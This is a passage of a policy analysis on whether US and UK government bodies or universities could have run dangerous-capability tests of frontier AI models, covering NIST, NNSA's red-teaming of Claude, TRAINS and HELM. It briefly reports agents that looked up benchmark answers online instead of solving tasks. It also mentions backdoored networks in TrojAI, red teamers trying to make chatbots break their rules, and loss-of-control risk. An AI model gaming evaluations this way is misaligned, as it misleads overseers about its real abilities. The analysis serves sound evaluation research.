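NIST later ran tests for DARPA's media forensics programme, in which teams tried to detect edits in images and videos. For IARPA's TrojAI programme, NIST staff prepared large sets of neural networks, some with a hidden backdoor that made the network misbehave when a particular trigger appeared. Teams submitted detection software, and NIST ran it on networks the teams had not seen. Of the older programmes, TrojAI was the closest to frontier testing, because it required staff who could train AI models, tamper with them and test them securely. NIST also developed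 Dioptra, software for measuring how well machine learning models withstand attacks such as poisoned training data, and released a full public version in 2024.

Defence and intelligence agencies helped start or pay for much of this work. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, traces even the face recognition tests to a Defense Department counterdrug effort. NIST was therefore more practised at measuring progress on problems that another agency had defined than at deciding which threats to test for, which is the first step in a dangerous capability evaluation.

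The AI Risk Management Framework gives advice on governing, identifying, measuring and managing the risks of AI. NIST did not test any models to produce it.

### How the face recognition tests worked

The Face Recognition Vendor Test was NIST's best-known test of AI systems. Grother and Ngan (2017), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) (Ongoing) Still Face 1:1 Verification*, set out the rules for software that decides whether two photographs show the same person. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions*, explained the order of work:

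1. A developer signed an agreement and sent in its software. Any organisation in the world could take part, free of charge. NIST received compiled code, which it could run but not easily read.
2. NIST ran the software on sample images to check that the outputs matched those on the developer's own computers.
3. NIST timed it. The 2017 rules allowed one second to turn a standard photograph into a "template", a numerical summary of the face, and five thousandths of a second to compare two templates.
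4. NIST ran the full evaluation on photographs it did not give to developers. They included visa photographs, police mugshots and images from child exploitation cases.
5. NIST published the results under the developer's name, and updated the comparison whenever another algorithm finished the test.

For each pair of photographs, the software gives a similarity score, and it declares a match if the score reaches a threshold *t*. NIST knows who is in each photograph, so it can calculate two error rates:

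- False match rate = pairs of different people scoring at least *t* ÷ all pairs of different people
- False non-match rate = pairs of the same person scoring below *t* ÷ all pairs of the same person

Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. To compare developers fairly, a tester can set each one's threshold to give the same low false match rate, then see whose software misses the fewest genuine matches.

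By 2019 developers could submit only one new version of their software every four months. Grother and colleagues wrote that NIST limited submissions because it had finite computing power and because frequent attempts would let developers tune their software to the test data.

These tests could be very large. For a December 2019 report on demographic differences, NIST tested nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million images of over 8 million people. NIST held the tests every two to four years until 2017, when it began letting developers submit software at any time, partly because companies wanted more frequent results, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018).

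### What would carry over to frontier models?

NIST's methods for keeping tests fair carry over well to language models. A model trained on the test questions can score well without having the ability being tested, so secret test data matter at least as much as they did for face recognition. NIST also knew how to test competing products under equal conditions and limit repeat attempts. Nearly 100 developers had volunteered software knowing that NIST would publish its error rates, which suggests that AI companies might have trusted the agency with access too.

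Elicitation would have been much harder to adapt. A face recognition company wants the highest score it can get, so it tunes its software itself. NIST tested that software as delivered, without training it or letting it adapt to the test images. A chatbot company has no comparable reason to seek a high score on a test of whether its chatbot can help someone with a pathogen, since a high score could delay the release. The testers therefore have to do the elicitation themselves, and NIST's staff would have needed to take on work that their best-known test deliberately left to developers.

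Agents conflict with almost every technical rule of NIST's face tests. The software had to run without interaction, give the same output for the same input whatever had happened before, and make no contact with outside servers. If NIST caught software trying to open a connection, it would stop all tests of that organisation's software and delete the organisation's reports. An agent could not attack a simulated network under those rules. NIST could have reused its experience of isolating untrusted software, but would have had to build most of the test environment from scratch.

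Scoring is also harder. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, but a model can give a partly correct plan for a cyberattack, or a correct one that nobody expected. TREC is more useful here than the face tests, because its assessors had been judging open-ended results since 1992.

NIST had many of the subject experts who could write and grade such tests. One of its six laboratories specialises in chemical, biological and materials measurement. In its budget request for fiscal 2024, NIST (2023) put its work on cybersecurity and privacy at $97.7 million and its work on health and biological measurement at $40.2 million. Most of these experts developed measurements, standards and guidance, so they would still have needed to learn how attackers work, and some of that information is secret. NIST could keep test photographs secret, but it usually invites anyone to take part and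 publishes the results, which suits a test of passport gates better than a test of bioweapons knowledge.

NIST also let developers decide what it tested. It stated in May 2024 that, as a neutral party, it did not select systems for its evaluations or test technology that the owner had not submitted (NIST 2024). A government that worries about catastrophic misuse can't wait for developers to volunteer their models. CAISI later tested DeepSeek's models, which anyone could download, so there was evidently no legal obstacle to testing unsubmitted models inside NIST. But CAISI had to depart from a convention that other NIST scientists regarded as part of their neutrality.

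### Staff, money and leaking buildings

NIST's AI programmes were small, with an existing base of 28 positions and $35 million according to its fiscal 2025 budget request, published in March 2024 (NIST 2024). The British institute had 23 technical researchers at about the same time, but they had one main task, while NIST's AI staff also worked on standards, guidance and other research. A mandate to concentrate on frontier models would have made a real difference even without new posts.

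Congress repeatedly gave NIST less for AI than the agency requested. Anthropic's *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023) compares several years of budget requests with what NIST received. Congress last met a request in full for fiscal 2020, which brought 12 new posts, and AI staffing levelled off from early 2022. NIST sought an extra $25 million for AI in fiscal 2021, $15 million in fiscal 2023 according to NIST (2022), and only $5 million in fiscal 2024, part of it for testbeds for "regular benchmarking and evaluation of AI systems". NIST therefore had a plan for regular AI testing before the British taskforce existed, although the plan's stated aim was trustworthy AI in general rather than catastrophic risk.

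The National Academies' *Technical Assessment of the Capital Facility Needs* (2023) found that 63% of NIST's research facilities fell below the Commerce Department's standard. Federal News Network's *Leaky roofs, power outages are symptoms of deferred maintenance at NIST* reports an $834 million maintenance backlog. According to the American Institute of Physics' news coverage of the study, researchers lost 10% to 40% of their working time to building problems, which also made it harder to recruit and keep staff.

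A leaking building does less damage to a test of a chatbot than to an experiment with sensitive instruments, and testers can rent computers elsewhere. NIST's shortage of suitable computers was more relevant. In 2017 each of the face recognition programme's graphics machines had two processors with 12 gigabytes of memory each, and Grother and Ngan warned developers who needed these machines to expect long delays. NIST would have needed far more computing power to fine-tune large models or run open-weight ones.

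Biden's executive order gave NIST the mandate in October 2023 without most of the money. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) noted that in fiscal 2024 Congress funded the new institute but cut NIST's overall budget by more than 10%. Senators had also filled the budget with earmarks for projects outside the agency, according to Axios' *Congress stuffs NIST's budget with hundreds of millions in earmarks* (2024). AIP reported that NIST froze hiring, took on fewer students and postdoctoral researchers and reduced some programmes. Its director, Laurie Locascio, told Congress that the agency was "cutting to the bone" but had so far protected its workforce, according to FedScoop's *NIST would ‘have to consider’ workforce reductions if appropriations cut goes through* (2024).

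### What NIST's own scientists built after 2023

While the institute was recruiting, other NIST scientists started two programmes for evaluating generative AI. These programmes are the closest thing to a direct test of what the agency would have built using its own methods.

One of NIST's measurement programmes, NIST GenAI, began in 2024. In its first exercise, some teams submitted systems that wrote text, and others submitted software to distinguish that text from human writing. The exercise was a natural successor to the media forensics tests. It measured whether AI output could pass as human, not whether a model could help someone do serious harm.

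The other, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), was more ambitious. Its leaders came from fields such as linguistics, computer science, psychology and human-computer interaction, according to NIST's *ARIA Program Overview*. Rumman Chowdhury, whom the British taskforce had recruited in 2023, co-wrote the evaluation plan for its pilot. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, which included seven applications from five organisations. It tested each application in up to three ways: with a fixed set of prompts, with red teamers who tried to make the application break its rules, and with ordinary users.

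The tasks were deliberately harmless. In one, testers tried to get a chatbot to give away the plots of television programmes. The spoilers stood in for privileged material such as private data or "dangerous information" (NIST, 2025). Another application had to plan meals without breaking the user's dietary restrictions. A third had to give travel advice without inventing places or routes, so a tester might ask it for driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu.

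Seven annotators read the 508 resulting conversations. Even with such familiar subjects, they found it hard to agree on what had happened. In the first round, annotators had to judge 741 times whether the application had broken its rules, and 111 times (15%) they could not tell. After calibration, the pilot's 267 annotations included 49 violations. NIST then combined the annotations with testers' questionnaire answers to produce risk scores from 0 to 10. Three example applications scored 2.88, 4.29 and 6.30, but NIST warned that these scores could not be compared because they came from different applications and tasks.

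ARIA is careful research into how to measure AI in everyday use, and the British institute's studies of how chatbots influence people draw on similar skills. But an official deciding whether a new model is dangerous would have learned little from ARIA. Spoilers are a poor stand-in for dangerous knowledge because any viewer can recognise one, while judging a recipe for a toxin takes a specialist. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) reviews ARIA alongside similar public exercises and argues that the approach could work in many countries. That may well be right for privacy or bias, but members of the public are unlikely to find out whether a model can help a trained virologist.

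ARIA probably understates what NIST's scientists could have done, though. They knew that the new institute had the job of testing for dangerous capabilities, so they had good reason to choose other problems. Without the institute, some of them might have worked on cyberattacks and pathogens. ARIA does show how long a new kind of evaluation took them. NIST published a manual for planning evaluations of this type in September 2026, more than two years after announcing ARIA. NIST normally produces methods for others to use, but that is only part of testing capacity.

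### Would money and a mandate have been enough?

In April 2023, two months before the British taskforce began, Anthropic proposed that Congress give NIST 22 more AI posts and an extra $15 million, roughly doubling its AI staff. NIST would use some of the money to build a voluntary testbed for language models, based on the face recognition tests, to help developers find risks before release. Some in the safety community later supported more money for NIST, including Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and urged Congress to fund NIST in a statement published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024).

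Anthropic's other statements that spring show why money might not have been enough. *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (Anthropic, 2023) acknowledges that the field had no widely agreed methods for measuring the risks of open-ended systems. In June, Anthropic (2023) told the government that red-teaming talent was "almost exclusively" inside private AI labs. The company had an interest in presenting its staff as rare, and the claim leaves out ARC Evals. But if the claim was even roughly true, Congress could have created 22 posts at NIST without giving the agency anyone who knew how to elicit a model's abilities.

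NIST's March 2024 request points to the same difficulty. It would have added 44 posts for the institute and NIST's wider AI work, including 14 computer scientists, 12 IT specialists and 10 social scientists. Computer scientists would have earned between $99,097 and $163,796. Pay and benefits made up only about $5.7 million of the $47.7 million requested, while research contracts and grants accounted for more than half, so NIST evidently expected outsiders to do much of the work. With the money, it promised to evaluate three benchmarks on new testbeds in the first year and 12 in the fifth, compared with none without it. Agencies often choose targets they are sure to meet, but a programme that planned to evaluate only three benchmarks in its first year was not urgent.

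Critics of a NIST-led approach can also point to the agency's reliance on consensus. Congress ordered the Risk Management Framework in a law enacted on 1 January 2021. NIST asked for public comments that July, published a concept paper in December and drafts in March and August 2022, and released the final version on 26 January 2023. The whole process took almost 25 months, close to the two years that Congress had allowed. Other projects were quicker:

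| Work | Start | Finish | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Management Framework | law enacted, January 2021 | published, January 2023 | 25 |
| Face recognition round of 2012–13 | draft test plan, April 2012 | testing ended, December 2013 | 20 |
| ARIA pilot | programme described, May 2024 | report, November 2025 | 18 |
| Guide to applying the framework to generative AI | executive order, October 2023 | published, July 2024 | 9 |
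| US institute's test of OpenAI's o1 | Christiano appointed, April 2024 | results published, December 2024 | 8 |

The guide for generative AI took nine months because the executive order set a deadline and NIST was already planning the work in May 2023, as Nextgov's *Setting Emerging Tech’s Standards Dominates NIST’s 2024 Goals* (2023) reported. Testing also depends much less on consensus than writing standards does, because a standard is of little use unless companies accept it, while a tester can choose a method and publish it. When NIST drafted its face recognition test plan in April 2012, it allowed less than two weeks for comments. The testing itself was the slow part, and NIST had made it continuous by 2017.

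Federal hiring rules were less of an obstacle than they might seem. The institute was subject to them as part of NIST, yet it appointed Christiano within about five months of its creation. An ordinary NIST laboratory would have lacked the institute's political support, but the legal powers to make such an appointment existed. The hiring freeze would probably have delayed an ordinary laboratory more than the rules did.

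Fortune (2025) reported that when Elizabeth Kelly left the institute, she claimed no other group in the US government could match its technical skill, which would include the rest of NIST. She was not a neutral judge, but ARIA gives little reason to doubt her claim when it comes to dangerous capabilities.

If NIST had received a clear order and perhaps $15 million in early 2023, it could probably have been running automated tests of language models, with secret questions and decent statistics, within 12 to 18 months. The ARIA pilot took about that long without comparable urgency. Tests of agents and serious elicitation would have taken longer, unless NIST hired a few people who had already done such work. Those people need not have come from an alignment non-profit, but NIST's existing programmes had given its own staff little chance to learn the skills.

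A team of NIST's permanent scientists might not have been more secure than the institute, either. CyberScoop (2026) reported that by early 2026 the agency had lost more than 700 positions since Trump returned to office. Congress gave NIST's AI work $55 million for fiscal 2026, including $10 million for CAISI, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). That left $45 million for AI work outside the institute, over a quarter more than the $35 million base of two years earlier, even though the agency as a whole was shrinking.

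## Could national laboratories, defence or intelligence agencies have done it?

NIST had little experience with weapons or classified information. The Energy Department's national laboratories, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had plenty, and far larger budgets. On paper, they were better placed than NIST to find out whether a model could help someone build a bomb or break into a network. Some of them have since tested frontier models, so there is now evidence of their ability as well as their resources.

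### Weapons knowledge, secure computers and cyber ranges

The most valuable asset of these laboratories and agencies was knowledge that AI companies could not easily get. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the American nuclear arsenal, employs people who know which facts would help a bomb-maker most. Much of what they know is "restricted data", a legal category of secret information about nuclear weapons, so they can't simply tell a company what to test for.

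NNSA also had powerful computers. Its head, Brandon Williams, said in 2026 the agency had been the world's leading customer for high-performance computing for 30 years because it simulates thermonuclear explosions (FedScoop, *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*).

The Pentagon had experience with machines that attack networks. DARPA, its research agency, began building a National Cyber Range more than a decade before AISI had any ranges. In 2016 it held the Cyber Grand Challenge, a tournament in which computers found, exploited and repaired software flaws without human help. In August 2023, two months after the British taskforce began, DARPA announced a successor, the AI Cyber Challenge, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to support the competitors. A defence agency could therefore get the leading developers to cooperate at that early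 stage. But the challenge was about using AI to find and repair software flaws, not testing unreleased models for dangerous abilities.

Other defence programmes studied the weaknesses of AI systems. From 2019 DARPA paid for research on protecting machine learning from deceptive inputs, and IARPA ran the TrojAI contests on tampered models. In 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office worked with Humane Intelligence, Rumman Chowdhury's non-profit, on an exercise in which more than 200 clinicians and health analysts looked for faults in chatbots for military medicine. These programmes mostly tested whether the armed forces could rely on an AI system, whereas a dangerous capability evaluation measures what a hostile user could do with one.

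President Biden's executive order of October 2023 brought the Energy Department closer to that second question by telling it to develop tools for evaluating whether AI could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats, among others. So the government had given part of the job to the national laboratories before the US institute had a director.

### NNSA's tests of Claude

In the best-documented case, NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, the month Paul Christiano joined the US institute. It tested whether people could misuse the model, which Anthropic had released in March, to develop nuclear weapons. Anthropic used its partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare the model for government use. The tests took place in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed that nobody had run a frontier model in such an environment before.

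The public learned of the tests seven months later, from Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). By then the pilot also covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic did not disclose the findings but planned to share them with scientific laboratories so that the laboratories could run their own tests. It is still unclear whether Claude revealed anything dangerous, how many people tried to make it do so, or how skilled they were at elicitation.

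After about a year of red-teaming, the two sides began to build a classifier, a program that would recognise dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons. Anthropic describes the process:

1. NNSA used its red-teaming to write a list of signs that distinguish questions about weapons from questions about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that it could share with the company.
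2. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier.
3. Anthropic generated test prompts from examples that NNSA supplied. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Using invented prompts protected the privacy of Claude's users and allowed NNSA to keep its secrets.
4. NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled the prompts correctly. Anthropic revised it, and they repeated the cycle.

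Anthropic announced the result on 21 August 2025, 16 months after the first tests. The classifier had caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. These figures also reveal the make-up of the test. If *p* is the share of harmful prompts, and every error was a harmful prompt that the classifier missed, then:

(1 − 0.948) × *p* = 1 − 0.962

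This makes *p* about 0.73, so a test of 300 prompts would have included only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that raises no false alarms on 80 harmless prompts could still have a true false-alarm rate of almost 4%. That would be a serious problem, because nearly all real conversations about nuclear topics are innocent. If 10 in every 100,000 were dangerous (an invented figure), a false-alarm rate of just 1% would produce roughly 1,000 false alerts alongside about nine genuine ones.

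Real use was harder than the test. Anthropic ran the classifier on a limited share of Claude's traffic (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025), and it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

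NNSA clearly met one of the five conditions for comparable testing capacity, because the developer acted on its work. It arguably helped produce something others could reuse, since Anthropic offered to share the approach with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But both models in the published accounts were already public when NNSA tested them, and NNSA published no findings about what the models could do.

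None of the accounts mentions a recruit from the safety community on the government side. They name one official, Wendin Smith, who oversaw counterterrorism and counterproliferation at NNSA. Anthropic did the machine learning for the classifier, and its safety teams count as part of the safety community under the broader definition. The case is therefore good evidence that weapons experts can improve a developer's safeguards when the developer supplies the engineers, but weaker evidence that they could have drawn out a model's full ability on their own.

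### The TRAINS taskforce

In November 2024 the US institute tried to combine the agencies' knowledge with its own skills. It set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, and took the chair. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members:

- the Defense Department, including its AI office and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence
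- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency, CISA
- the National Institutes of Health

They were to develop new tests together and carry out joint red-teaming exercises. By May 2026 more than 10 agencies were taking part.

The laboratories did not necessarily send weapons scientists. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's two representatives were Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist who led a subcommittee on AI literacy, and Nathan Hodas, who led the laboratory's investment in generative AI, according to PNNL (2024). Baweja expected the taskforce to let experts evaluate models before deployment. Hodas said his colleagues had "worked hard to integrate AI into every part of our mission". The laboratory therefore had staff who used AI, though using it is different from testing it for dangerous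 abilities.

TRAINS gave these experts a way to access unreleased models through the institute. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, says evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's tests and regularly give feedback through the taskforce. The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also allow testing in classified environments, and developers frequently provide models with reduced safeguards or none. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, but NIST did not say how many involved other agencies. No published evaluation appears to credit TRAINS with a particular finding, so it is hard to tell whether the taskforce is a working laboratory network or mainly a committee.

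The government put a new institute with a $10 million budget in charge of a group that included the NSA and the nuclear laboratories. Politics may partly explain this choice, since companies find a civilian agency easier to deal with. But the choice also suggests that the larger organisations did not already have their own teams for testing frontier AI.

### Chips, access and the right to publish

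Secure facilities were less of an advantage for testing AI than for designing weapons, because the newest models need the newest chips. In 2026 American intelligence agencies did not have enough of Nvidia's latest processors to run current models from OpenAI and others on their classified networks. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, which relays a New York Times report, says that the White House approved $9 billion for more chips, subject to Congress's agreement. NNSA had no agency-wide authorisation for a cloud system that could process secret and restricted data until mid-2026, when it announced one for a system it had built with Amazon (NNSA, 30 June 2026). Williams said that the government could no longer tolerate procurement cycles of five to seven years.

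Access to models was also more delicate for a defence department than for NIST, because the department wants to use the models as well as test them. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons, shows how these aims can conflict. KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under a rule meant for threats from foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged the designation in court and lost in September, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026).

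A developer might reasonably hesitate to give an unreleased model, without its safeguards, to a customer that could punish the company over a contract. But the dispute did not end cooperation. The Decoder reports that Anthropic was likely to keep supplying the NSA, under a contract that barred the model from processing Americans' data. NNSA's tests had also gone ahead for a year without a public quarrel. Defence agencies could get access, but the terms depended on their other business with the company.

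Secrecy is the most lasting limit. An agency can tell a developer what it found and say nothing in public, as NNSA did. This may be the right choice for a bomb design, but it prevents outsiders from checking the method and other testers from learning from it. Not all of that secrecy is necessary. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that export controls have long used public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods secret.

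### The NSA's new role

In June 2026 President Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the security agencies a much larger part in testing. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order gives NIST only a consulting role.

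The White House said it had met the 1 August deadline for its AI framework, but would not disclose the framework's contents or say when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

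This is poor evidence of what the NSA could have done in 2023. The agency has since had three years of other people's methods to draw on, and finishing a framework in 60 days is much easier than building good tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also finds it unclear what resources the agencies have for the technical work, since the order provided no new money.

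The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch its errors. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint independent assessors from its federally funded research centres, which include parts of MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. They already existed in 2023 and were probably among the most realistic alternatives to a new institute. However, their earlier work on AI and cybersecurity does not prove that they could elicit a frontier model's abilities.

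### GCHQ, the National Cyber Security Centre and Dstl

Britain had similar bodies on a smaller scale. GCHQ and its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) knew how states and criminals break into networks. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) studies chemical and biological weapons at Porton Down. GCHQ also had AI researchers. Adam Beaumont, for example, ran an AI laboratory in government before joining AISI.

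Most of what these bodies published about AI up to the end of 2023 was advice. The NCSC issued principles for the security of machine learning in 2022 and, with CISA, guidelines for building secure AI systems in November 2023. Both documents explain how to protect an AI system from attackers, but neither assesses what an attacker could do with a model. If GCHQ or Dstl tested frontier models in 2023, they did not publish the results.

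The Frontier AI Taskforce took advice from security officials but looked elsewhere for its researchers. Perhaps the agencies had too few machine learning specialists to spare, in which case GCHQ could not have done the job quickly. Ministers may equally have wanted a body that could hire foreigners, publish its work and host an international summit. In that case GCHQ might have managed the tests but not those other things.

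In November 2024 the government created a Laboratory for AI Security Research, whose partners included GCHQ, the NCSC, Dstl, AISI and several universities. It started with about £8 million, roughly an eighth of AISI's annual budget. By then AISI, a civilian body, had been testing unreleased models for at least nine months, so the security agencies joined a field that AISI already led.

### How much time would clearances and hiring have taken?

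In 2024 the American government took about eight months, on average, to process a new top-secret clearance. If an agency had received permission to hire in June 2023 and spent two months choosing people, its recruits would have had their clearances around April 2024, also when NNSA began to test Claude. The British taskforce, which did not require the highest clearance for every job, had started pre-deployment testing by February.

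Agencies could have avoided much of the delay from security vetting. Their existing staff had clearances, and new recruits could have written agent software and practised on public models while they waited for theirs, because only the most sensitive test questions and answers had to be secret. Vetting would have limited whom agencies could hire more than it slowed them down, because in the United States a top-secret clearance normally requires citizenship, and in Britain developed vetting usually requires long residence.

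The national laboratories had looser hiring rules than NIST. Contractors such as Battelle run nearly all the laboratories, so most of their scientists are not federal employees and federal pay scales do not apply. A laboratory could probably have paid an AI engineer more than NIST, though still much less than OpenAI.

A laboratory or intelligence agency given a clear order in mid-2023 could plausibly have run simple tests of AI models' nuclear or cyber knowledge within six to nine months. Tests of AI agents would probably have taken 12 to 18 months, because staff would have had to learn skills that were new everywhere. Borrowing three or four experienced people from a company would have shortened that time. An order alone does not produce such people, as CISA's case shows. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, a bill from November 2026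 would create a pilot programme for CISA to bring in AI specialists from national laboratories, research centres, universities and companies.

### Should the US institute move to Energy, War or State?

In 2026 some members of the House science committee discussed moving the institute from the Commerce Department to the Energy Department, the State Department or the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department). Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, learned of the talks from two anonymous sources.

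The supporters argue that Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with a tester's duty to report dangers. Among the other departments, Energy has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, War understands military uses, and State has experience of international negotiation.

There are good reasons to doubt that moving the institute to another department would help. The Energy Department leads the Genesis Mission, the administration's project to speed up scientific discovery with AI, so it has its own reasons to want AI to advance quickly. Putting the institute in the War Department would tie testing to disputes like the one with Anthropic. The State Department has diplomats but no comparable laboratories. Moving the institute also would not give it legal powers or protect it from the White House, and it could lose staff who had joined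 a civilian science agency and expected to publish.

Congress has looked at more modest changes. The study in the science committee's June bill would cover only moves to another part of Commerce or to a separate agency within it. A draft of the broader Great American AI Act would also keep the institute in Commerce and have it license independent organisations to audit AI models.

A rival proposal would leave the institute where it is and give the decisive tests to the NSA. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November 2026. Commerce would write the regulations. Developers would have to give the NSA access for 30 days before release, extendable by another 30, and would generally have to follow its recommendations. Gottheimer argues that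 outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

The bill would solve the problem of consent, which a change of department cannot do. It would also rely more on judgements that the public could not check. In mid-September, none of the science committee's AI bills had yet reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Their main author, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a December vote on a combined package. Transformer does not expect the institute to leave NIST soon.

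### Strong on nuclear risks, weak on loss of control

Whether these bodies could have replaced the new institutes depends on the danger being tested for. The table gives a rough judgement for a government that started in mid-2023 without recruits from the safety community.

| Danger | What the security bodies already had | What they lacked | Likely capacity after 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | weapons scientists, secure sites | model engineering, which a developer could supply | strong |
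| Cyber | expert attackers, cyber ranges | agent software, elicitation | strong |
| Chemical and biological | specialist laboratories | elicitation, studies of novices | fair to strong |
| Weak safeguards | experience of attacking computer systems | practice with jailbreaks | fair |
| Loss of control | engineers who analyse accidents | researchers who had studied deceptive or autonomous models | weak |

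The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) did the testing for nuclear risks, which shows that an existing agency could do it. A recruit from the AI safety community would have added little to the agency's judgement of a bomb design.

The agencies' offensive cyber staff would have had to learn to build AI agents, but they could have recognised a successful attack immediately. Testing in biology would probably have been slower, because it needs studies of human uplift. Los Alamos National Laboratory had an early chance to study something similar, again in partnership with a developer. In July 2024 it and OpenAI announced an evaluation of whether a model could help people carry out standard laboratory tasks.

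Loss of control is the security agencies' weak point because they had few people who worked on it and little reason to look for it. The TRAINS announcement lists nuclear, biological, cyber and conventional military risks, among others, but not AI systems that escape their operators' control. Trump's order covers only cyber abilities. Gottheimer's bill, which would give the NSA more power than any American tester has had, adds only chemical, biological and radiological weapons.

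## Could university machine learning groups have done it?

University researchers were testing language models in public before any government asked them to. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), from a Stanford project known as HELM, was perhaps the most thorough early effort, and it was published seven months before the British taskforce began. It is the best evidence that academics could have done part of the job.

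### What Stanford's HELM project measured

Before Liang and colleagues' study, developers had mostly chosen their own tests. The study found that the average model had results for only 17.9% of the 16 scenarios the team considered central, and that some prominent models had no test in common. Each scenario combined a task, a type of text and a language, such as answering questions about news articles in English. The team first mapped what anyone might want to measure, then chose a subset based on coverage, usefulness to ordinary users and feasibility, and recorded what they had left out.

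The team scored the core scenarios on up to seven metrics, including accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness to changes such as typing errors, and toxicity. Another 26 scenarios tested particular skills and risks. The researchers tested 30 models from 12 organisations in 4,939 runs. They paid $38,001 to use commercial models and used about 19,500 hours of processor time to run the open ones. Assuming a price of $2 an hour, computing cost about $77,000 in total. Salaries must have cost far more, since the paper has 50 authors.

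Stanford kept adding models to HELM. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) uses scores for 37 models from one version of HELM and for seven new models from the next. So by the summer of 2023 a university group met three of the five conditions for comparable testing capacity. It had its own test suite, published its results and gave away its software.

HELM was not a set of dangerous capability evaluations, though. The closest it came was a test of disinformation, in which the largest models wrote realistic headlines to support a given claim but were less consistent at urging people to act. It had no tests of cyberattacks or pathogens.

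The researchers also deliberately did little elicitation. They gave every model the same simple prompts so that they could compare the scores fairly, and acknowledged that more sophisticated prompting would get better results. They knew how much the format of a prompt could change a score. One open model, OPT, scored 79.1% on a common-sense test when each possible answer came in a separate prompt, but only 30.2%, close to guessing, when one prompt listed all the answers. Researchers who documented that problem so carefully could probably have learned to search for a model's best performance if somebody had asked them to.

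### University tests of agents

In 2023 Princeton researchers built InterCode, which let a model run commands on an isolated computer and see the results, and added capture-the-flag puzzles to it. That October a Princeton-led team released SWE-bench, in which a model has to fix real faults in open-source software. In August 2024 Stanford researchers released Cybench, 40 tasks from hacking competitions, which the US institute used in testing OpenAI's o1. Academics were therefore learning to build agent tests at about the same time as the new institutes.

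The best recent example is *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025). This group, also led from Princeton, ran 21,730 attempts by agents built on nine models, across nine benchmarks, for about $40,000. Setting up a single benchmark had sometimes taken a person a week, and running it could take several more weeks. The group's software spreads the work over hundreds of virtual machines and finishes in hours.

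The team then had a language model search the records for odd behaviour. Some agents had looked up the benchmark online instead of solving the task, and others had used the wrong credit card to book flights. The search also exposed a flaw that had leaked test data to one agent, so the team threw out those results even though it had already paid for the runs. A government institute needs to be just as suspicious of its own scores.

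The project by Kapoor and colleagues shows that universities had strong agent engineers by 2025, but it is weaker evidence that they had them in 2023. The researchers covered coding, web navigation, science and customer service, and left cybersecurity for later.

### Access, computing power and the pressure to publish

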